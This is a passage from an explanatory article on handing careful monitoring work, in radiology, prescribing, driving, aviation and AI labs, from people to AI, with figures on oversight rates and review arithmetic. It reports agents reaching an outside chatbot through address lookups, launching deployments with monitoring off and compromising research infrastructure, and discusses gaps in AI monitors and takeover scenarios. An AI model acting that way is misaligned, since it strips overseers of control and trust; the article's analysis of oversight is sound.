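# Will careful human monitoring be handed to AI that outperforms people?

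## What careful monitoring is, and what handing it over would mean

Careful monitoring means people closely watching work in which mistakes can do serious harm. Examples include radiologists reading scans, pilots flying on autopilot, regulators deciding on a new medicine, officers in charge of weapons, and engineers testing an AI system before its release. They each watch a process, judge whether it is going wrong, step in when it is, and answer for the result. AI systems already do parts of this work. Hospitals, armies, regulators and AI companies have to decide how much more to give them as they come to outperform people. Passing a monitoring job from people to AI is a handover, which many writers call a "handoff".

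### The parts of a monitoring job

A radiologist at a breast-screening clinic might work with software that has already scored every scan and circled anything suspicious. The radiologist examines the circled areas and, if there is time, the rest of the scan, compares it with the woman's previous one, and decides whether to call her back for more tests. The radiologist then signs the report.

In this job, watching means going through the images as they come in, and judging means deciding whether a pale patch is a tumour or a fold of ordinary tissue. Intervening means overruling the software on a single scan and recalling the patient or, more rarely, taking the software out of use when its scores begin to drift. The person who signs the reading answers for the result. If the clinic misses a cancer, the patient and perhaps a court will want a person who can explain the reading and bear the consequences.

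A clinic can hand over these parts separately. It could leave the watching to the software, so that the radiologist opens only the scans with high scores. It could also accept the software's judgement on those scans. The software would take over intervening only if somebody connected it to the booking system and let it recall patients. Answering for mistakes is harder to hand over, because nobody can sue a program or take away its licence. The blame for a missed cancer would presumably fall on the hospital or the manufacturer.

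Handing one part of monitoring to AI may also weaken the parts people keep. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence shows it is wrong, and deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. A radiologist affected by either is a weaker check than the one described in the clinic's paperwork. Using the same system in many places also creates a risk of correlated failure, in which they all make the same error at once. Two hundred clinics with the same software may all miss the same kind of tumour, whereas two hundred radiologists make many mistakes, but mostly different ones.

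### How close AI stood in late 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all of it. A handover can start before either exists, because a monitoring job needs only some of those abilities. It usually does need an agent, which is an AI system that takes many steps towards a given goal by itself, using tools. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that besides its model, an agent has a "harness" (the software that supplies its tools, memory and permissions), an environment to act on, and a person or institution that delegates authority to it. A weak model can have broader permissions than a strong one. So even as AI becomes more capable, monitoring is handed over only when somebody grants it the authority.

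By late 2026, AI had improved greatly on tasks with checkable answers, but it lagged on work that calls for judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found that public models were improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities were getting harder to measure. METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a person needs for them. In METR's original results, that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also asked models to design new tests for AI systems, which is a monitoring job. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, though the newest models had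 moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. That is short of AGI, but perhaps not by much. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, unless somebody deliberately slows AI development, 2027 will bring AI systems so good at research that a company would choose them alone over the world's best human team without AI.

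METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates an AI agent's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the successful times. It runs the agent on each task, typically six times, then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form the curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the November update added far longer ones. Time horizons are easy to misread, because an agent may finish a 16-hour task in much less than 16 hours, and its horizon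 doesn't indicate how long people can safely leave it alone.

A monitoring job also needs far better than even odds of success. If b were 1 (a value chosen only for illustration), an agent with a 16-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 10 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The individual horizons are also less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to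 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Much monitoring should probably be judged by how often the software errs and whether its errors cluster, rather than by task length. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and by that rule a year of screening is a task of a few minutes, repeated. Errors do seem to cluster in METR's data. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent built on the older model GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A checker with that pattern would miss some problems every time, so running it again would not catch them.

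### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when nothing happens until they approve it, like a radiologist who must sign each report before it leaves the clinic. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. The crew of a Patriot air-defence battery, for example, can call off an automatic engagement. A person is out of the loop when they neither approve the system's actions nor watch over them. The usual example is an armed drone that picks and attacks its targets with nobody supervising it, but a clinic that files low-scoring scans without anyone opening them has also put its radiologists out of the loop for those scans.

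The labels describe a formal arrangement, which can leave the human with little influence. A radiologist with a few seconds per scan is in the loop but may have almost no effect on what happens. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

### Execution, review and decision-making

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides the work of AI companies into execution, review and decision-making. Execution is doing the work, such as writing research code. Review is monitoring AI agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their goals, plans and results. Decision-making is setting the direction of research and authorising steps that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if they turned out wrong, such as releasing a new model. In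 this account, the handover is complete only when AI agents have both the ability and the authority to do all of this without people.

The same division applies in the clinic. The software executes when it reads the scan and drafts a report, and the radiologist reviews the draft. Recalling a patient is a decision. Letting the software read scans at all is a much larger decision, probably made by a committee.

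There is reason to expect people to hand execution to AI first, and review to follow as a result. Pistillo and colleagues draw on Amdahl's law in computing to argue that a process runs only as fast as its slowest stage. Suppose drafting a report takes eight minutes and the radiologist's check takes two. Software that drafts instantly makes the clinic five times as fast. As the software improves, the human check accounts for more of the remaining delay, until the clinic can only get faster by shortening the check.

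By late 2026, people had handed decisions to AI less than other work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a company where agents carry out well-defined research tasks that take several days, while people set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Pistillo and colleagues regard handing over decisions as the dangerous step, partly because a reviewer may find it harder to spot a bad aim in a research strategy than in a few lines of code.

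### Trust handover and decision handover

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, makes a different distinction in a draft essay, *Types of Handoff to AIs*. Trust handover means putting AI in a position where it could do serious harm if it chose to, and relying on it not to. Decision handover means letting AI make the decisions in practice, even if a person still signs off on them. Either can be small or large. A programmer who lets an AI write most of a codebase, knowing that it could plant security holes unnoticed, has handed over a little trust, and one who presses a key to accept every suggestion has handed over some decisions. On a larger scale, an AI company might rely on AI that could seize control of its data centres, or a government might approve whatever treaty its AI has negotiated.

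The essay explains decision handover with a child king and his grand vizier. Nobody overrules the king, but an outsider who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war or change its taxes should study the vizier and can mostly ignore the king. One commenter adds a subtler case, a president who makes every decision personally but bases it on briefings written by an AI. The circle on the radiologist's screen plays a similar role on a smaller scale.

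The two are worth separating because either could in principle happen without the other. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI systems become able to take over months before they run anything openly, and during those months they still obey orders from executives and politicians. The authors find the reverse possible but hard to imagine, with AI making all the important decisions under controls so tight that it could not do harm. They also separate two reasons for refusing to put AI in charge, distrust and disagreement over goals. A nonprofit's board might be sure that a candidate for chief executive would never lie to it or resist dismissal, and still not hire her because she would take the organisation in a direction the board does not want. For AI, both worries come under alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims its developers and users intend.

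The idea of trust handover is a little strained for a simple scan reader, because such software has no plans and the clinic relies on its accuracy. The idea fits better when the software is a general agent with access to records, prescriptions and other machines. The essay's hospital example is of this kind. Managers let an AI system make many decisions about patients because it is more competent than the staff, and in doing so they also rely on it not to kill anyone.

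One commenter on the essay doubts that trust handover is a usable concept. The employees of a company could destroy it if they all decided to, and workers as a class could dispossess shareholders, yet nobody says that shareholders have "handed over trust". The commenter also notes that the essay treats a system of AI watchdogs as a way of never handing over trust, but elsewhere treats something very similar as one form of doing so. If the definition can shift like this, a forecast of trust handover by a given year is hard to prove wrong, and people who seem to disagree about it may only be using the words differently. The commenter further doubts that anybody will ever make a decision that feels like handing over trust. On this view, it is better to ask how much oversight there is, how well designed the checks are, and how much power sits with one AI system rather than several competing ones.

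The authors concede that the idea is hard to measure and ask for better terms. They say they need some way to answer people who call a plan safe because humans will still make the important decisions. That seems a fair use for the concept. But the objection is a reason not to treat trust handover as an event with a date, and an inspector could try to answer the commenter's questions.

The idea of decision handover holds up better, because the vizier story contains a test. If the software's scores alone predict every recall at the clinic, the radiologist may have stopped deciding, or the software may be right every time. Their agreement isn't enough to establish which. The clinic could find out using seeded flaws, which are known errors planted in the work to measure how often checkers catch them. It could slip in scans with confirmed tumours that the software has marked as clear, and count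 how many the radiologist finds.

Neither kind of handover covers accountability for the report. Another commenter asks where accountability fits, and the essay does not address this. The categories of execution, review and decision-making also leave it out. An organisation could hand over all of that work and still have to name a person who is accountable for it.

### Will it happen, and should it?

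Whether careful monitoring will pass to AI is a separate question from whether it should. The first is a forecast that depends on costs, competition, law and what organisations are already doing. The second is a judgement that depends on how often each arrangement fails, how bad the failures are, and what people value apart from accuracy, such as governing themselves. The two are easily confused. *Types of Handoff to AIs* expects most powerful actors to hand over trust too early and decisions too late. The order of events is a prediction, but "too early" and "too late" are judgements, and a reader can accept one without the other. A commenter makes the same point more heatedly, urging people not to treat a handover as reasonable merely because it is likely.

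People hold five competing views on the second question. One is that a monitoring job should go to whichever person or machine does it better on measured results. Another is that people should keep the final say through reserved decisions, which an organisation or a law says only a person may take. Supporters of scalable oversight want people to go on supervising, using methods that let them judge AI work they could not do or check unaided, usually with help from other AI. Others would prepare for deference, which means relying on an AI's judgement for a whole class of decisions without checking each one, but they would defer only once the AI had earned it. The fifth view is that people should slow the handover or refuse it, at least until someone can show that the AI is safe to rely on. The same person can hold different views for different jobs, and might be happy to hand over the scans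 but not the weapons.

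## How far the handover had gone by late 2026

By late 2026 the handover had gone furthest inside the companies that build AI. AI agents wrote most of the code and other AI systems did most of the routine safety checking, while people still chose research directions and approved releases. The handover had been slower in medicine and transport, where it happened one narrow task at a time, usually with a regulator involved.

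### Code, tasks and agents at AI companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes some of the fullest figures. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders had been quoting 90% or more, but their figure included scripts and experimental code. The 80% counts only merged code that the company could trace to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. By November, Pistillo and colleagues note, Anthropic put Claude's share of merged code above 90%.

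The volume of code matters more for monitoring than the share written by AI, because a person could still read every line whatever the share. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much. But reviewers have to deal with all the code that arrives, useful or not, so the eightfold figure is the relevant one for monitoring.

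Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, grades the company's research and development work on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work was at or above the level called "AI collaborates", where agents do large pieces of a task under close direction, and people make the decisions and fit the pieces together. At the next level, "AI leads", an agent completes most of a task from a broad request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. It did not work fully autonomously in any category that Anthropic measured.

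The 26% shows that within six months, people went from directing the steps of about a quarter of the work to approving its outcome. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues take it to mean that safety assessments and deployment decisions are increasingly passing to agents, but the definition doesn't support this. People still approve the output of work that AI leads, at least formally, and later in the same report the researchers find that consequential go/no-go decisions remain under human control.

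About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. OpenAI instead measures how long its agents run, in eight-hour workdays. Until June, their total running time was less than the hours its research staff worked. OpenAI reported that by mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for each human workday, and its November update raised that to 5.7. These ratios suggest that the research staff could follow only a small part of the agents' activity, even if they did nothing else all day. They don't measure how much of the research AI is doing, because an hour of agent time is not worth a fixed amount of human time.

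Some of that activity is itself monitoring. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that in January most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August the agents were doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, though high-level planning was still a minimal part of their work. They seem to be better at monitoring than at some kinds of coding. As Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. So monitoring can be handed to AI before AI has mastered the work being monitored, though agents that fail about one check in five still need somebody to back them up.

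Most of these numbers come from the companies themselves. The main outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers interviewed staff, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that they also analysed internal data over about 11 weeks. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to a summary by Globaia, the comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, and METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up, mainly by assisting researchers. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

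Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's conclusion, because they can't retrace much of the reasoning behind it.

### How much of the agents' activity people review

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of what agents do inside OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's March 2026 account of how it monitors its internal coding agents implies that people reviewed between 0.001% and 0.01% of the agents' sessions. Anthropic does not publish its total number of sessions, so Pistillo and colleagues estimate it from the number its AI monitors flag. The monitors flag about 100,000 session transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. That implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts, of which people read about 50.

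Fifty in 50 million is one in a million, or 0.0001%, and fifty in 100 million is half that, so the headline figure is the top of OpenAI's range. For Anthropic, it is at least a hundred times too high.

The estimate uses round numbers, and Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform. More importantly, it counts only dedicated safety review. Engineers who ask an agent for a code change and read the result are also reviewing its work, but nobody has counted those reviews. The other 99.99% therefore can't be assumed to go unseen by people, though it is unclear how carefully they look. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic document warning that the company's teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

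A tiny share of human review would be fine if the AI filters passed on the right cases. A bank's fraud team, for example, sees very few of the day's card payments. Anthropic uses automated filtering and AI-written summaries to narrow 100,000 weekly flags to the 50 transcripts that people read, about one in 2,000. If the filters discard a serious case, probably nobody finds out. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate the summaries or the human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Apollo Research has tested both companies' AI monitors by planting flaws in real agent records, but no company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want a reporting standard to include such tests.

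Monitoring also has gaps. OpenAI reports monitoring its frontier models in most but not all settings, and its agents have launched deployments with monitoring switched off.

Anthropic has also handed much of the first reading of code to Claude. An automated reviewer now checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. Anthropic's engineers had missed the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. When the company tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of those bugs, though it would presumably have missed the rest.

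Intervention has stayed with people more than monitoring has. In one case OpenAI disclosed, an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot through the internet's address-lookup system. An AI monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run didn't end until two and a half hours after that. Some monitors can block a single action on their own, but the agent can then look for another route at machine speed. Long delays like OpenAI's are a reason to let AI stop other AI without waiting for a person, which would hand over another part of the job.

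### Prescriptions in Utah

In medicine, Utah has approved a pilot in which physicians check an AI's prescriptions less closely as it treats more patients. The pilot began on 5 October 2026, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). It lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatment to new patients without a doctor's visit. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. The physician then reviews decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and from then on checks only a weekly sample.

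In the first stage, a physician can stop a prescription before it is issued. In the second, a physician reviews it afterward and can only correct the treatment. By the third, doctors review only a sample to check whether the system as a whole is drifting, so most patients receive a medicine that no doctor has considered for them. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Nolla's system chooses the treatment instead of continuing one that somebody has already chosen, though only from a short list of products applied to the skin.

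The short list matters because checking 500 patients can't rule out a low rate of serious errors. If the physicians found no serious error in all 500, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or about one patient in 170. (When a check of n independent cases finds no errors, the upper end of the 95% confidence range is roughly 3/n.) That rate may be tolerable for an acne cream but would not be for a blood thinner, where a similar pilot would need many thousands of supervised cases before it could justify moving to a weekly sample.

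The pilot also differs from what happened at the AI companies because Utah set out publicly, in advance, when the human checks would loosen, so anybody can dispute the thresholds. At Anthropic and OpenAI, people examine only a tiny share of the agents' activity, largely because the agents produce so much, and no comparable public schedule governs that share.

### Cars and airliners

The best safety evidence for removing a person altogether comes from robotaxis. Kusano and colleagues (2025), at the robotaxi company Waymo, examined 56.7 million miles its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, the cars had 85% fewer crashes causing a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo's own staff did the analysis, but it was published in a peer-reviewed journal and used crash reports that companies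 must file with the regulator. The mileage was too small to draw conclusions about deaths, since American drivers have only a little more than one death per 100 million miles.

Waymo still employs remote staff, but they do not drive the cars. When a car can't interpret something, such as an odd arrangement of traffic cones, it sends a question to a remote worker, who looks at the camera views and answers it or suggests a path. This doesn't quite fit the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop", because the worker sees mainly the situations in which the car has requested help. If the car misreads a situation with high confidence, it may not send a request. Anthropic's reviewers are in much the same position, because they read what the AI monitors select for them.

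In airliners, by contrast, autopilots have long done most of the flying in cruise, and the case for keeping two pilots rests on their monitoring. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot rest while the other watches alone, as a possible step towards a single pilot. A study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which the agency published in 2025, concluded that with current cockpits nobody could sufficiently show that letting one pilot rest was as safe as keeping two at the controls. The difficulties included the lone pilot falling ill or asleep, and having no second pilot to cross-check the first.

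The two fields also started with different safety records. Robotaxis replace ordinary drivers, who crash fairly often. A single-pilot airliner would have to be as safe as a two-pilot one, which is among the safest forms of transport, and a few million uneventful flight hours would not be enough to prove that it was.

### What drives the handover

Speed is the strongest motive at the AI companies. By Amdahl's law, if people's work takes up a share h of the original time and AI does everything else k times faster, the whole process runs 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k) times faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, people's work takes 20 of them, and AI does the rest 50 times faster. The other 80 hours shrink to 1.6, so the project takes 21.6 hours and runs 4.6 times faster. People's work now takes up 93% of the time. If they hand half of it to AI, the project takes 11.8 hours and runs 8.5 times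 faster than it originally did.

| Hours that people hold, out of 100 | Hours the project takes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21.6 | 4.6 times |
| 15 | 16.7 | 6.0 times |
| 10 | 11.8 | 8.5 times |
| 5 | 6.9 | 14.5 times |
| 0 | 2.0 | 50 times |

Each human step removed saves the same 4.9 hours but adds more to the speed-up than the one before it, and removing the last step adds more than removing all the earlier ones together. A company trying to run as many research projects as possible in a year cares about the speed-up, so it gains by far the most from removing the last human check. A clinic with a fixed number of scans cares more about the hours saved, and gains no more from removing the last check than from removing the first. The pressure to remove people entirely should therefore be much greater in AI research than in a hospital.

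The law already applies at Anthropic. The company reports that human code review became a new bottleneck once engineers began merging far more code. Pistillo and colleagues cite the company's figure that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. Without that wait, such a session would finish in a fifth of the time.

The formula overstates the gain from removing people when something else is also slow. OpenAI says computing power also limits progress and expects it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Suppose that 20 of the same project's 100 hours go to training runs that agents can't speed up, and people do another 20. The project then runs 2.4 times faster than it did originally. If agents take over the people's work too, it runs 4.6 times faster, well short of 50. A company can also speed up human review by adding reviewers who work in parallel,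 as long as their checks don't depend on one another.

Saving money explains only part of the handover. By mid-August a researcher in OpenAI's top tenth by usage was using more than $7,000 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest users at $23,000 a day by November. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but sums this large are hard to explain as savings on salaries, and the company is paying for speed. Saving money is a more natural motive in medicine, but having a doctor approve every prescription saves little of the doctor's time, so most of the saving comes in the later stages of a scheme like Utah's.

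Speed matters because the companies are competing. Pistillo and colleagues point to Anthropic's expectation that an early advantage could compound into a lasting lead once models help to build their successors. Anthropic also argues that a pause by one company alone would mostly change who was in front, and it says it would expect to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did so too. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also urged the industry to slow down. METR was taking measurements at Anthropic in those same weeks, and the company was speeding up. The leaders may well be sincere, but their competitive position is still a reason to expect the handover to continue unless something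 binds the companies to slow down together.

### When AI research could run without people

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated that such a system was a few years away. Pistillo and colleagues go further, writing that the companies expect the handover to be complete between 2027 and 2028. They cite OpenAI's target and a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

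OpenAI describes its target as an AI researcher that works under human supervision. The company says it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Its March 2028 date is a forecast of what the system could do, not of whether anybody will let it do so unsupervised. OpenAI says that decision should depend on keeping human control and on democratic choices.

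Anthropic gives no date in *When AI builds itself*. It expects that AI systems could manage tasks that take several weeks in 2027, and warns that full recursive self-improvement could arrive before most institutions are ready. But on present evidence, it thinks AI will most likely do much of the development while people still set the directions and judge the results. The AI Futures Project expects faster progress, with superhuman AI researchers in 2027, though both could be right for a while if companies had such systems and kept people in charge of them.

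Much of the difference comes down to research judgement, on which there is little evidence. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone off course, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged the answers. The best model in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. In 127 others, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Such a model can give a useful second opinion to a researcher who is stuck, but it would replace many good decisions with worse ones if it made every decision.

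In a more impressive experiment from April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized commercial models. Agents could already run a research project when they had a clear score to aim for, but people still decided what to score.

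### Where people have kept or taken back control

Agents still need more help than their running hours suggest. OpenAI found that, over six months, people stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Udinmwen reports that by November the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

OpenAI has also shown that a company can tighten control and accept a short delay for safety after a serious incident. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, while staff strengthened the research environment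 and extended the monitoring.

On 7 August, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure systems because of early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59%. Increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed. Researchers had mostly moved their work to models that the new rules did not cover. Restricting one system may therefore slow the handover less than it appears to, if agents elsewhere in the company keep working as before.

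Both companies have since discussed limits that would apply more widely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, insists that the industry must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He was responding to a proposal by Pachocki that each company commit not to train models past certain common limits until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. One measure for the limits would be how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but notes that this one does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Pachocki's plan was still a proposal in early December 2026.

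Chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and other senior staff still decide on large training runs and releases. No law or public commitment settles which of these decisions must stay with them as AI agents improve. In a filing for its stock-market listing in November, Anthropic said it was considering requiring people to review and approve certain decisions as agents take on more of the research, but it has not said which decisions.

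## The case for handing over once the machine does the job better

On this view, a monitoring job should go to the person or machine with the better measured results. If an AI system is more accurate than the people who check it, their wrong corrections harm patients or passengers, and the checking uses time that skilled people could spend elsewhere. Supporters argue that a hospital would not keep an inferior blood test because its staff were attached to it, and that the same should apply to an inferior human reviewer.

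The boldest recent case for handing over comes from medicine. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed doctors at five mental tasks, from questioning the patient to managing chronic disease. They expect doctors who correct such an AI to make its results worse. They forecast that AI good enough to work alone will be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030 (quoted in Axios, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Two of the four authors have money at stake, since Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist and Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai.

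The American Medical Association wants AI to stay in a supporting role. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked Axios whether anyone with chest pain would really want a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to treat them in an emergency room. Many people probably wouldn't, but a supporter of the handover would reply that the answer depends on the odds of surviving, which the question leaves out.

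### The arithmetic of a human check

Suppose an AI system errs at rate e. A reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly overturns a share f of its correct answers. After review, the combined error rate is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the new ones the reviewer adds. A reviewer might, for example, correct half of the AI's errors (c = 50%) and overturn one correct answer in fifty (f = 2%). If the AI errs 10% of the time, this reviewer cuts the error rate to 6.8%. If the AI errs 1% of the time, the same reviewer raises it to about 2.5%, which adds nearly 15,000 errors per million decisions.

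The reviewer is no worse in the second case, but a better AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. Review reduces errors only while the AI's error rate, e, is above f/(c + f), which for this reviewer is about 3.8%. If the AI errs 1% of the time, a reviewer who still catches half the errors would have to overturn fewer than one correct answer in 200 to reduce errors overall. If it errs once in a thousand answers, the limit is about one in 2,000.

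A reviewer who approves everything has a c and an f of zero. Such a reviewer adds no errors, but the hospital pays a salary for nothing. Reviewers drift towards approving everything as their attention fades.

The formula treats all errors alike, but in breast screening a missed tumour is much worse than an unnecessary recall. Suppose the software has cleared 10,000 scans, ten of which contain a tumour. The same reviewer finds five of the tumours and recalls about 200 healthy women. The number of errors rises from 10 to about 205, but the review is still worthwhile if missing a tumour is more than about 40 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. In general, if the AI's errors are K times as bad as the reviewer's, review helps when K × e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f.

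Now suppose the software has flagged 1,000 scans, of which 100 contain a tumour. The reviewer rightly dismisses 450 of the 900 false alarms and wrongly dismisses two of the tumours. This cuts errors from 900 to 452, but it does more harm than good if missing a tumour is more than 225 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. A clinic that put the ratio at 300 should let the reviewer add recalls but not cancel them, though it would do the opposite if it only counted errors. So the case for handing over can be strong for one kind of override and weak for another within the same job.

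### Experiments with people, AI and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of these experiments resemble a setup in which a human reviewer can overrule the AI.

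The researchers measured differences with Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. The combination beat people working alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain. But it did worse than the better of the two partners, by 0.23. (Comparing a pair with whichever partner scored higher is a little harsh, because the higher score is partly luck.)

Whether people or the AI did better alone matters more for the handover than the average does. Combining the two produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone where people were better, but a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone where the AI was better.

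In one of the pooled tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In another, classifying images of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. By the override formula, people classifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to get from 73% to 90%. If people in the hotel task corrected a third of the AI's errors, they must also have spoiled about 18% of its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, a reviewer's overrides become less useful as a check at about the point where the AI overtakes the reviewer, which is when many organisations would most want to rely on the AI.

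Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. Results varied greatly between experiments, and the split explains only some of that variation. The average loss of 0.54 therefore doesn't establish how review would affect a particular job, but it is a reason to measure that effect before paying for review.

### Doctors with and without language models

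*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that tested 50 doctors on written cases. Doctors who could consult a language model scored a median of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who could consult it gained little of that advantage.

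Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to fix this by changing how the doctor and the model worked together. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the doctor, then list where the two analyses agreed and disagreed and criticise both. Seventy doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the AI's opinion before answering, and the other answered first. Doctors who didn't know where each answer came from graded them.

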